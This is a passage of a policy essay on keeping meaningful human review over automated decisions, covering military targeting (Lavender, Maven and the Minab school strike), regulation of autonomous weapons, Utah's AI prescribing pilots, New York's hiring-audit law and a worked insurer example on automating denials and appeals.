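The best-known public figures of this kind concern Lavender, an Israeli military system. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, that the army had used Lavender early in the Gaza war to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the army had checked a sample of several hundred selections, found about 90% correct, and then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer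 described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the person was a man.

The army denied this account. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Outsiders can't verify either account without the lists and review records.

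If the officers' account is accurate, an error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, although the army didn't attack everyone on the list. The 20-second check could have caught few of them. The officers reportedly treated a woman's name as a sign of a mistake, because the armed groups' fighters are men. If 100 of the 3,700 were women, catching every one would still leave 3,600 men wrongly marked.

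The report described other mistakes, such as marking a man who had been given a militant's old phone or who shared a militant's name. An officer could spend an hour confirming that such a person was male without discovering the mistake. The review time is alarming, but by this account the bigger problem is that the check was almost unrelated to the errors it was supposed to catch.

### The school in Minab

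On the first morning of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day there, and about 260 pupils were present, according to the Asser Institute.

Counts of the dead differ. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157, including 123 children. The local prosecutor gave 156, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and in March the Asser Institute gave a figure of at least 175.

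The building had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American databases still listed it as a military site. Torpey, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite images show separate walls and entrances by about 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. One American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never saw the note.

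Early reports mostly blamed people. On 11 March, *The New York Times* reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible (Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*). Klare quotes the officials' description of "human error in wartime". *The Washington Post*'s sources gave much the same account (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had built the target list. Albergotti argued that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because comparing the images or searching the internet could have revealed the school.

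In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for software. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review said that planners had fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some of Central Command's staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag old records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

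These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People let the database go out of date, software helped move the entry to the top of a list, and reviewers failed to catch the error, perhaps because some assumed the software had already checked for it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). He is probably right that a person held the approval role, but this doesn't establish what that person saw.

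The checks weren't independent either, since one stale database entry could mislead all of them. The analyst's 2019 note was the independent evidence, but it was in the wrong system.

Since the strike, Palantir has added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and Torpey reports that they have caught some anomalies. So software could have helped here, as Albergotti argued. But Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, said that militaries rarely get features for preventing civilian harm because they rarely ask for them (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

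### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, offers one possible reason why users might expect too much of such a system. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice, which some received from a human analyst and others from an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how reliable the adviser was said to be.

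People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty and how the adviser was described also mattered.

The participants were members of the public making choices without real consequences, so the study can't show how Central Command's targeting staff behave. Still, it suggests that an introductory course could leave reviewers more trusting than before. Training should at least cover what a system doesn't check, because a reviewer who knows that Maven doesn't check how old a record is has a specific reason to check it herself.

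### Eighty-six seconds a target

American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. If one team had reviewed 1,000 targets that day, one after another, it would have had

24 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 86.4 seconds for each.

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, which gives the same imaginary team about four minutes each.

Neither figure estimates how long anyone spent on a real target. Forty-two teams working in parallel around the clock could have given each of the 1,000 targets an hour. Reviewers could also have done much of the work in the days before the war, and many of the sites had been on the list for years. To conclude that review was superficial, an investigator would need to know how many teams there were, how long they worked, how many targets were new, and when someone had last checked each old one.

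The publicly available staffing figures are for specialists who work on reducing civilian harm. Bloomberg's sources said that these teams across the Pentagon had shrunk by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's group had gone from ten to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. TribLIVE reported that Central Command's spokesman denied that only one person was doing this work but wouldn't give another number. A former Pentagon employee told the same outlet that the no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools, were no longer being updated.

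Suppose one of these specialists needs 30 minutes to check a site and can spend six hours a day on this work. Checking 1,000 sites takes 500 hours, or about 83 working days for one person and a little over eight for a team of ten. Either could have checked a list that existed for years, but only the team could have checked it again shortly before an attack.

Speed has military value because an opening assault is most effective before the enemy can move. That is a good reason to hurry a decision about a mobile missile launcher, but a much weaker reason to hurry one about a building that had been in the same place for over a decade, in a war whose start date Washington helped to choose. A court asking what was "feasible" should therefore look at the months before the strike as well as the final minutes.

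### An investigation that hasn't reported

The Pentagon opened a fuller investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg's sources said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked when the report would be released, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

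The UN mission, which reported first, concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". In its view, the United States had known of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and had acted recklessly. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

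The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which isn't legally binding. Shalev reports that the mission had written to Washington three times and received no reply. A forum can question an institution in public without getting an explanation.

The finding also concerns a state. Convicting a person would require evidence of what that person knew, such as the age of the entry on the commander's screen, any warning someone dismissed, and whatever the reviewers recorded in the final two days. The American military holds that evidence. Without it, people could easily blame an analyst who failed to update a database or an officer who clicked "approve", the kind of person Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The decisions to set the pace and cut the staff were not about a school, and officials made them much earlier.

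Software should make such an investigation easier in one respect, because Maven could log which records it used and when each user opened them. But even a perfect log would do little for the families in Minab if only the Pentagon could read it, and the Asser Institute warns that military secrecy already limits what investigators can see. It also warns that targeting systems are often hard to explain and audit.

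### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never had a clear definition. The vague wording is meant to allow for differences between systems, since one that intercepts missiles needs faster decisions than one that picks buildings to strike, but it also makes the requirement difficult to enforce.

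The directive also applies poorly to Minab. It covers weapons with autonomous functions, and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Maven recommends targets and people decide whether to strike them, so a military could follow the directive and still approve a strike based on an outdated record that nobody had checked.

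On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Anyone holding a commander to the 2023 wording should therefore first check whether it still applies. The rewrite also has to deal with disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions.

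The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed more specific rules in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase about human judgment but adds requirements that an outsider could test. According to Liang, systems would need:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop the system;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
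- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic used to select targets.

The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Because it covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, it might apply to software like Maven. The record-keeping rule is most relevant to Minab, if "data" includes the age and source of each entry. The near-miss rule could be just as useful. If an analyst found a school on a target list before a strike, other commands could learn from the report.

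Testing may be harder to secure. The draft assigns much of it to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would get through Congress.

The military is expanding its use of autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

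### A supplier tries to set limits

The AI company Anthropic tried to impose limits by contract. Its language model, Claude, had worked with Maven since late 2024, helping users generate target lists. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

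The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from military work. Klare reports that the Pentagon recruited other suppliers, including OpenAI, to take over Anthropic's role. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, issued under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

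The government's argument is serious because voters can remove the officials who decide how a country fights but have no such power over a software company. A commander also needs to know that a system won't stop working during an operation because its supplier disapproves. Anthropic's defenders can reply that any company may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and that "lawful" is a weak limit while the government is rewriting its own policy on autonomous weapons.

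A supplier's refusal, like the refusals on the insurer's role map, is a weak check if someone else will readily do the job. It also doesn't make the Pentagon accountable, because the Pentagon doesn't have to explain its strikes to Anthropic. The disputed safeguard wouldn't have protected the school, because it concerned weapons that act without a person's approval, and by the available accounts a person approved the strike on Minab.

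## Deciding whether to automate the next role, and with what safeguards

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it couldn't decide which targeting roles people should keep. Only the institution that makes the targeting decisions, or a body with authority over it, can decide that. The best time to decide is before each role is automated, because afterwards the experienced staff have moved on and returning the role to people means giving up what automation saved.

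### Six questions for each proposal

Whoever wants to automate a role should first find it on the role map and then answer six questions in writing.

1. What have tests shown? The institution needs the error rate on a random sample of real files that an experienced person has reworked. It also needs to know what share of seeded errors (known mistakes planted in a queue) the current staff catch, and what share the new arrangement catches.
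2. Who approves the step? It shouldn't be the person whose budget benefits from it. One senior manager then owns the step by name.
3. What will the institution measure afterwards, and how often?
4. Which result sends the work back to people? The institution should fix the number before launch, because later there will always be a reason to wait another month. Someone must also be able to switch the system off without asking permission.
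5. Who would do the work then? The answer should give names, the hours each person could spare and the date each last decided a case by hand.
6. What will the whole decision chain look like after this step?

The sixth question needs a separate test, in which the institution runs a hundred old files, including some with known mistakes, through the planned chain from intake to appeal. It counts the mistakes that nobody catches and the roles in which a person could still reach a different result. If it repeats the test after automating each role, with some new files each time, it can see a gradual decline that would not show up in any single business case.

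The institution should also check whether its capacity for review and appeals will grow with the number of decisions, as Stanford Law School's essay recommends. If software doubles the number of claims an insurer can decide, three appeals handlers may no longer be enough.

An institution or its regulator can then choose among several safeguards, which address different failures.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
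|---|---|---|
| Written justification and public approval | Using a system that is unsuitable, or relying on untested reviewers | Months of delay |
| Impact assessment | Harm that nobody considered beforehand | Staff time |
| Named senior owner | A decision that nobody answers for | Little money; some excess caution |
| Staged handover | Mistakes that appear only in real use | Duplicate work at the start |
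| Quota of cases decided by hand | Loss of skill | Reviewers' hours |
| Independent appeal with power to obtain evidence | Mistakes the institution won't admit | Time on each case |
| Presumption when records are missing | A broken audit trail | Paying some unfounded claims |
| Strict liability with insurance | Harm without provable carelessness | Premiums; some useful systems withdrawn |
| Outside audit | Reports that flatter the institution | Fees; efforts to avoid coverage |

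### Making an agency justify the system first

Green proposes the most demanding approval process, which is meant for high-stakes decisions by government agencies. The agency first writes a report justifying the system. Some uses are ruled out however accurate the system is, and Green would include facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

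- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, the algorithm can decide most cases. Too much human involvement may even make the results worse.
- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, people should decide alone.
- In the two mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency adds the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

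If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test people and the algorithm together before using it on real cases, first with members of the public in a lab and then with practitioners. Green found that no existing policy required such testing.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans and respond to public comments, as they already do for new regulations.

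There is no direct evidence that the full process works, since Green was proposing something new. Robodebt is a good argument for the first stage, because officials would have had to defend income averaging in public before sending any letters. But officials who misled the Cabinet might have misled the public too. The process suits a benefit agency better than a bank, which has no electorate. A bank could give the approval role to a board committee, but the baker would still have no say.

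Canada has a lighter requirement. Federal agencies must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use an automated system in decisions about people. The answers place the system in one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. At the top two, a person must make the final decision. Green objects that under policies of this kind, agencies evaluate the algorithm but assume the human reviewer will perform well.

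Agencies may not carry out an assessment even though it costs fairly little. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found only sporadic use of impact assessments and audits in the UK public sector. It also reports interviews with 17 people involved with AI in public services, some of whom described council staff secretly putting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT. An approval procedure can't review a system that nobody has proposed, so whoever draws the role map should also ask staff what they already use.

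Naming a senior owner, as British financial firms must, costs even less, but the owner still needs to know what they own. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law that would make hospitals record six things about every AI tool: its version, its class, the patients it covers, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review it, who is told about failures, and who is legally responsible. A bank's board could ask each owner for the same list once a year.

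### Utah's staged handover

Utah's pilot with Nolla Health, which began in October 2026, lets AI issue new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews every prescription after the AI issues it for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can prescribe only topical treatments. Patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

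Utah's approval process has several good features. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can't approve a pilot alone, because the agency that regulates the field must also agree. Its *Regulatory Relief Process* explains that the office brings in outside experts, tries to break a demonstration version and asks for the company's insurance policy.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and covers only the services in Nolla's proposal. All parties must sign any change, which prevents the AI's role from growing unnoticed. This matters because Nolla is already exploring birth control, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical,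 medical or legal harm.

The first stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If doctors found no harmful prescriptions among the first 100, the true rate could still be about 3%, or about 0.6% if they found none among the first 500. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That helps, but patients may send worse photographs than those in the test cases.

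Utah's agreement with another company, Legion, sets pass marks as well as numbers of cases. Legion's AI renews certain psychiatric prescriptions and refers the patient to a clinician if, for example, it detects suicidal thoughts or the patient asks. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before any renewal, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Five disagreements would be enough to fail the first stage. A system that doctors disagreed with 3% of the time in the long run would still have about a 13% chance of passing that stage, but it would almost certainly fail the next one.

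Doctors can agree with the AI when it is wrong. If they see its answer before making up their minds, automation bias may raise the agreement rate, so some of them should decide without seeing it.

An earlier pilot suggests that a state can hold a system at the first stage. Doctronic's AI began handling renewals of common prescriptions in January 2026, and in November a practitioner still had to authorise every request (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Utah's medical board had urged the state to suspend the pilot in April because renewals require clinical reassessment. Public Citizen (2026) similarly objected that a renewal isn't just administrative, since the patient may have new side effects or overdue laboratory tests. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) promised the board a larger role in vetting and oversight.

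Caution also delays evidence about how well the AI works. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, because most measurements of benefits were scheduled for later stages. If a 12-month pilot spends ten months in its first stage, the state will learn little about how the AI performs alone unless it extends the pilot.

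In the later stages, when the AI makes the decision independently, a doctor employed by Doctronic will still appear as the prescriber, according to Drug Topics (2026). That doctor could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for the AI's decisions, although Doctronic has acknowledged that the company is also liable.

Utah's draft law is stricter about what counts as review. A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and must have the authority to change it. Nonalgorithmic lists five things that wouldn't count:

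- looking at some of the outputs instead of each one;
- reviewing an output that the patient has already received;
- making sure that the software worked, or that nobody left a form half empty, and nothing more;
- a default under which the output takes effect if no clinician steps in;
- review by someone with too many outputs, or too little time or information.

By this definition, Nolla's second and third stages don't include meaningful review. The draft would allow such systems only under a supervised agreement with the state. That is more honest than treating a weekly sample as a doctor's review of each patient.

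### Keeping people who can take the work back

A trigger for returning to manual work is useless if nobody can do the work. Evidence from colonoscopy suggests that experienced people may lose skill within months, which supports having them decide a quota of cases without the system. Nobody has established how large the quota should be. Deciding five loan files a week from scratch, at ten minutes each, would take a reviewer 50 minutes, less than 3% of a 30-hour week of review. Some of the files should be difficult, because those are the cases a reviewer will have to recognise when the system fails.

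The institution should also rehearse working without the software, for example by switching it off for a day each year and counting how many cases the staff finish and how many they get right. This would show whether the people named in answer to the fifth question can still do the job, and whether the old screens and forms still exist. New staff need the quota most, because they never did the work before automation.

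### Appeals, missing records and liability

An independent appeal helps only if the appeal body can see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe could examine fewer than 3% of eligible disputes about suspended accounts, mostly because platforms didn't send the content. An appeal body therefore needs the power to demand records and make binding decisions. It should also publish its reasoning and be able to order a review of similar cases. The tribunal that ruled against Robodebt in 2017 did neither, so the scheme continued. Even a strong appeal body rarely helps people who don't appeal, so the institution still has to check a sample of uncontested decisions.

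If an institution can't produce a record it had a duty to keep, a presumption would require the appeal body to assume that the record supported the customer, unless other evidence showed otherwise. Suppose an insurer loses the records of 240 of its 12,000 denials a year, or 2%. If a tenth of those customers appeal and each wins €6,000, the insurer pays €144,000. Spending an extra euro per denial on storage would cost €12,000. Some customers would win claims they didn't deserve, but the insurer can avoid those payouts by keeping its records.

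Utah's draft would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output had met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. To overcome the presumption, the patient would have to show that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. This seems a fair way to avoid blaming the clinician just for being closest to the error, because the presumption wouldn't protect the hospital or the developer. If it also protected the institution, the institution would benefit when its system lacked evidence that could have revealed an error.

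Strict liability would go further by making the institution pay for a wrongful decision even if nobody was careless. This would help people who can't prove that better testing would have changed their result. Utah's draft doesn't impose strict liability. If a system acts before a clinician reviews it, a patient could bring a malpractice claim against everyone who controls the system and recover the full amount from any one of them, but malpractice still requires a failure to meet the standard of care.

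Insurance ensures there is money to pay victims. An insurer can also demand tests and charge more for a risky system, although it has little evidence of the risk when a system is new. Doctronic says it has an AI malpractice policy, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet settled whether the company behind the AI is responsible in the way a doctor is. Premiums may also stay too low where most victims never claim. Strict liability therefore suits injuries from a faulty prescription better than loan refusals, which people often don't know were wrong.

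Holding individual reviewers liable can make their judgment worse. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in which 652 adults considered a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. If an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, so a doctor has a legal reason to agree with the AI. The share fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. An institution that wants its reviewers to disagree should accept the liability itself and publish how often the system is wrong.

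### New York's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an outside auditor check them for bias and to publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. According to Consumer Reports' summary of the study, *New Research*, 267 of the employers had open jobs that the law might cover. Of those, 14 had published an audit report and 12 had published a notice about the tools.

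The other 253 employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the students could have missed a few reports. As Fisher Phillips explains, the law also applies only when a tool plays the main part in the decision, so employers can avoid it by having human managers play that part. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool plays the main part, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

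The state comptroller's December 2025 audit called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city agency had found one, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency handled complaints inconsistently and rarely looked for violations itself. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

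New York City has a similar problem with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use.

According to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, some employers stopped using the tools altogether in response to the law, even without enforcement. Applicants gained only if the recruiters who replaced the tools were fairer, which the law doesn't measure.

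An audit requirement needs a register of the systems it covers, an agency that checks the register against real decisions, and a penalty for leaving a system out. New York's audits covered only differences by race and sex, so a tool could pass and still reject people for reasons unrelated to the job.

### An insurer proposes to automate denials

The invented home insurer receives 100,000 claims a year. Its coverage software proposes denying 12,000 of them, and claims managers approve or reject each proposed denial. They have 1,200 hours a year for this, or six minutes per proposed denial. The claims director proposes letting the software issue the denials itself, which would save all 1,200 hours.

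The insurer first has experienced adjusters rework 600 random proposals from scratch. They find 30 wrong, or 5%, which implies about 600 wrong proposals a year. The insurer also plants 200 errors in the managers' queue, and the managers catch 40, or 20%. Their review is a weak check because they work from the same file the software used and have little time to read it.

This does not settle the matter in favour of the software, because 20 of the 30 mistakes were in claims that depended on handwritten invoices or the phrase "gradual damage", a group that makes up only a tenth of the proposed denials. The insurer gives managers 40 minutes for each file in this group and has them decide before they see the software's proposal. In a second test, they catch 80 of 100 seeded errors.

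The table compares three arrangements. It assumes that a quarter of wrongly denied customers appeal and that human appeals handlers correct 80% of those denials.

| Each year | Now | As proposed | Managers decide only the difficult group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that a manager reviews before denial | 12,000 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Wrong proposals | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Corrected before denial | 120 | 0 | 320 |
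| Wrongful denials sent | 480 | 600 | 280 |
| Corrected on appeal | 96 | 120 | 56 |
| Never corrected | 384 | 480 | 224 |

The original proposal would leave 96 more customers a year wrongly denied than now. The third arrangement would leave 160 fewer, even though software would issue nine denials in ten. That reduction depends on the mistakes being concentrated in the difficult group, but the third arrangement would still beat the present one if that group contained just over a quarter of them. The sample suggests it contains two-thirds.

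The board's risk committee approves the third arrangement, which doesn't save the managers time. They spend 800 hours on the difficult group, 300 on checking a random sample of 50 automated denials a month, and 100 on deciding 150 ordinary files by hand to stay in practice. During the handover, managers approve the first 500 automated denials before they go out and recheck the next 1,000 afterwards. This adds about 1,000 hours of one-time work.

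The committee also decides that people will take the work back if four or more of the 50 denials in a monthly sample are wrong. At the current error rate of about 1.9% for this group, a false alarm would occur in roughly one month in seventy. If the rate jumped to 10%, the first sample would meet this threshold three times out of four. If it crept up to 4%, a single sample would do so only about one time in seven, so the insurer also adds up the results over six months.

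If the insurer took the work back, its staff would have to decide 900 denials a month by hand. At 40 minutes each, that would take 600 hours, or five people working 120 hours each. The insurer names two claims managers and three appeals handlers, who could do this for about a month while they put off their other work.

### Why the answer changes for appeals

A year later, the claims director proposes to automate appeals. The handlers hear about 640 appeals a year, 70 from customers whom the insurer wrongly denied and 570 from other customers. Each appeal takes 90 minutes, so the handlers spend about 960 hours a year on them.

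The first result favours the software, which catches 170 of 200 seeded errors (85%), while the handlers catch 80%. If the committee considered only this step and this test, it would have a stronger case for approving the software here than it had for denials.

The insurer then repeats the test with real mistakes, using 40 wrongful denials found in its reworked samples. It pays those customers, asks what they would have said in an appeal, and gives each file separately to the software and to a handler who doesn't know the answer. The handlers correct 32 and the software corrects 12. The software misses 70% of the real mistakes, compared with 15% of the planted ones, because it reads the photographs in much the same way as the software that wrongly denied the claims. The handlers do better because they phone the customers and learn about details such as the blocked culvert.

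If 70 wrongly denied customers appeal each year, the handlers would correct 56 of the denials and the software would correct 21. Using the software would therefore leave 35 more customers unpaid, and they would lose €210,000 in total at an average of €6,000 a claim. The handlers' 960 hours cost €48,000 at €50 an hour. Keeping the handlers is worth the money if the customers' losses count, but the insurer would save both sums by automating, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the claims director.

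The whole-chain review shows two more problems. Three of the five people who could take back the denials are appeals handlers, so automating their jobs would also remove the previous step's fallback. And a customer whose appeal fails can turn only to an ombudsman or a court, whereas a mistake in the managers' role can still be corrected on appeal.

The committee therefore refuses to let software reject appeals. It allows the software to collect documents and to grant an appeal straight away if the evidence clearly supports the customer, and a handler decides all other appeals.

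### When safeguards do more harm than good

If the tests in this example delayed the new arrangement by three months, about 40 customers were wrongly denied and never received money they would otherwise have been paid. The delay was still worthwhile, because without the tests the insurer would have adopted a proposal that harmed an extra 96 people every year. But another nine months of public consultation would have left about 120 more people without their money, and might have found nothing new.

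Delaying automation matters most to people who have no good alternative. The Utah Office of AI Policy estimates that shortages leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to mental health care. For some of them, the alternative to an automated renewal may be no renewal. A fair evaluation compares automated decisions with what people would otherwise get, which may be a late decision or none.

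Human decisions may also be worse than the software's, as the examples of Dutch student grants and American mortgages suggest. An institution that tests only the software won't discover, for example, that its managers catch only one error in five. Heavy rules for automation can then keep a bad human process in place because no one has compared it with the software.

Different rules in every state add to the cost. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that companies facing 50 sets of requirements may decide that smaller states are "not worth it". The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) proposes defined liability and insurance requirements, and a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do in medicine. It argues that decisions should depend on safety data instead of "professional turf wars". That concern is reasonable, because doctors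 have an interest in keeping the work, but a supermajority requirement would also make it hard to restrict AI when the safety data are bad.

Heavy safeguards can also encourage institutions to conceal automation. Strict rules that apply only when software decides give an institution a reason to add a token reviewer, as does the word "solely" in the GDPR. New York's law has the same weakness because it leaves out employers whose managers play the main part in the decision. Rules should therefore depend on what a wrong decision would do to someone and whether the institution could reverse it in time, not on whether a person signed it.

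Lighter rules are enough when a mistake does little harm, is easy for the affected person to notice and can be reversed quickly. The insurer could let software pay small claims for burst pipes, sort incoming mail or remind customers about missing documents. Each task still needs a named owner, basic records, occasional random checks and a phone number for someone who can fix mistakes. Software that pays a child benefit according to the child's age needs little more, because the rule leaves almost no room for discretion and a parent can check the amount.

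Favourable decisions don't always qualify, since a borrower can lose her home because of a loan she should never have received. The insurer's software for reminding customers about missing documents would be denying claims if it also closed them when customers didn't reply, so the insurer should have to answer all six questions before making that change.
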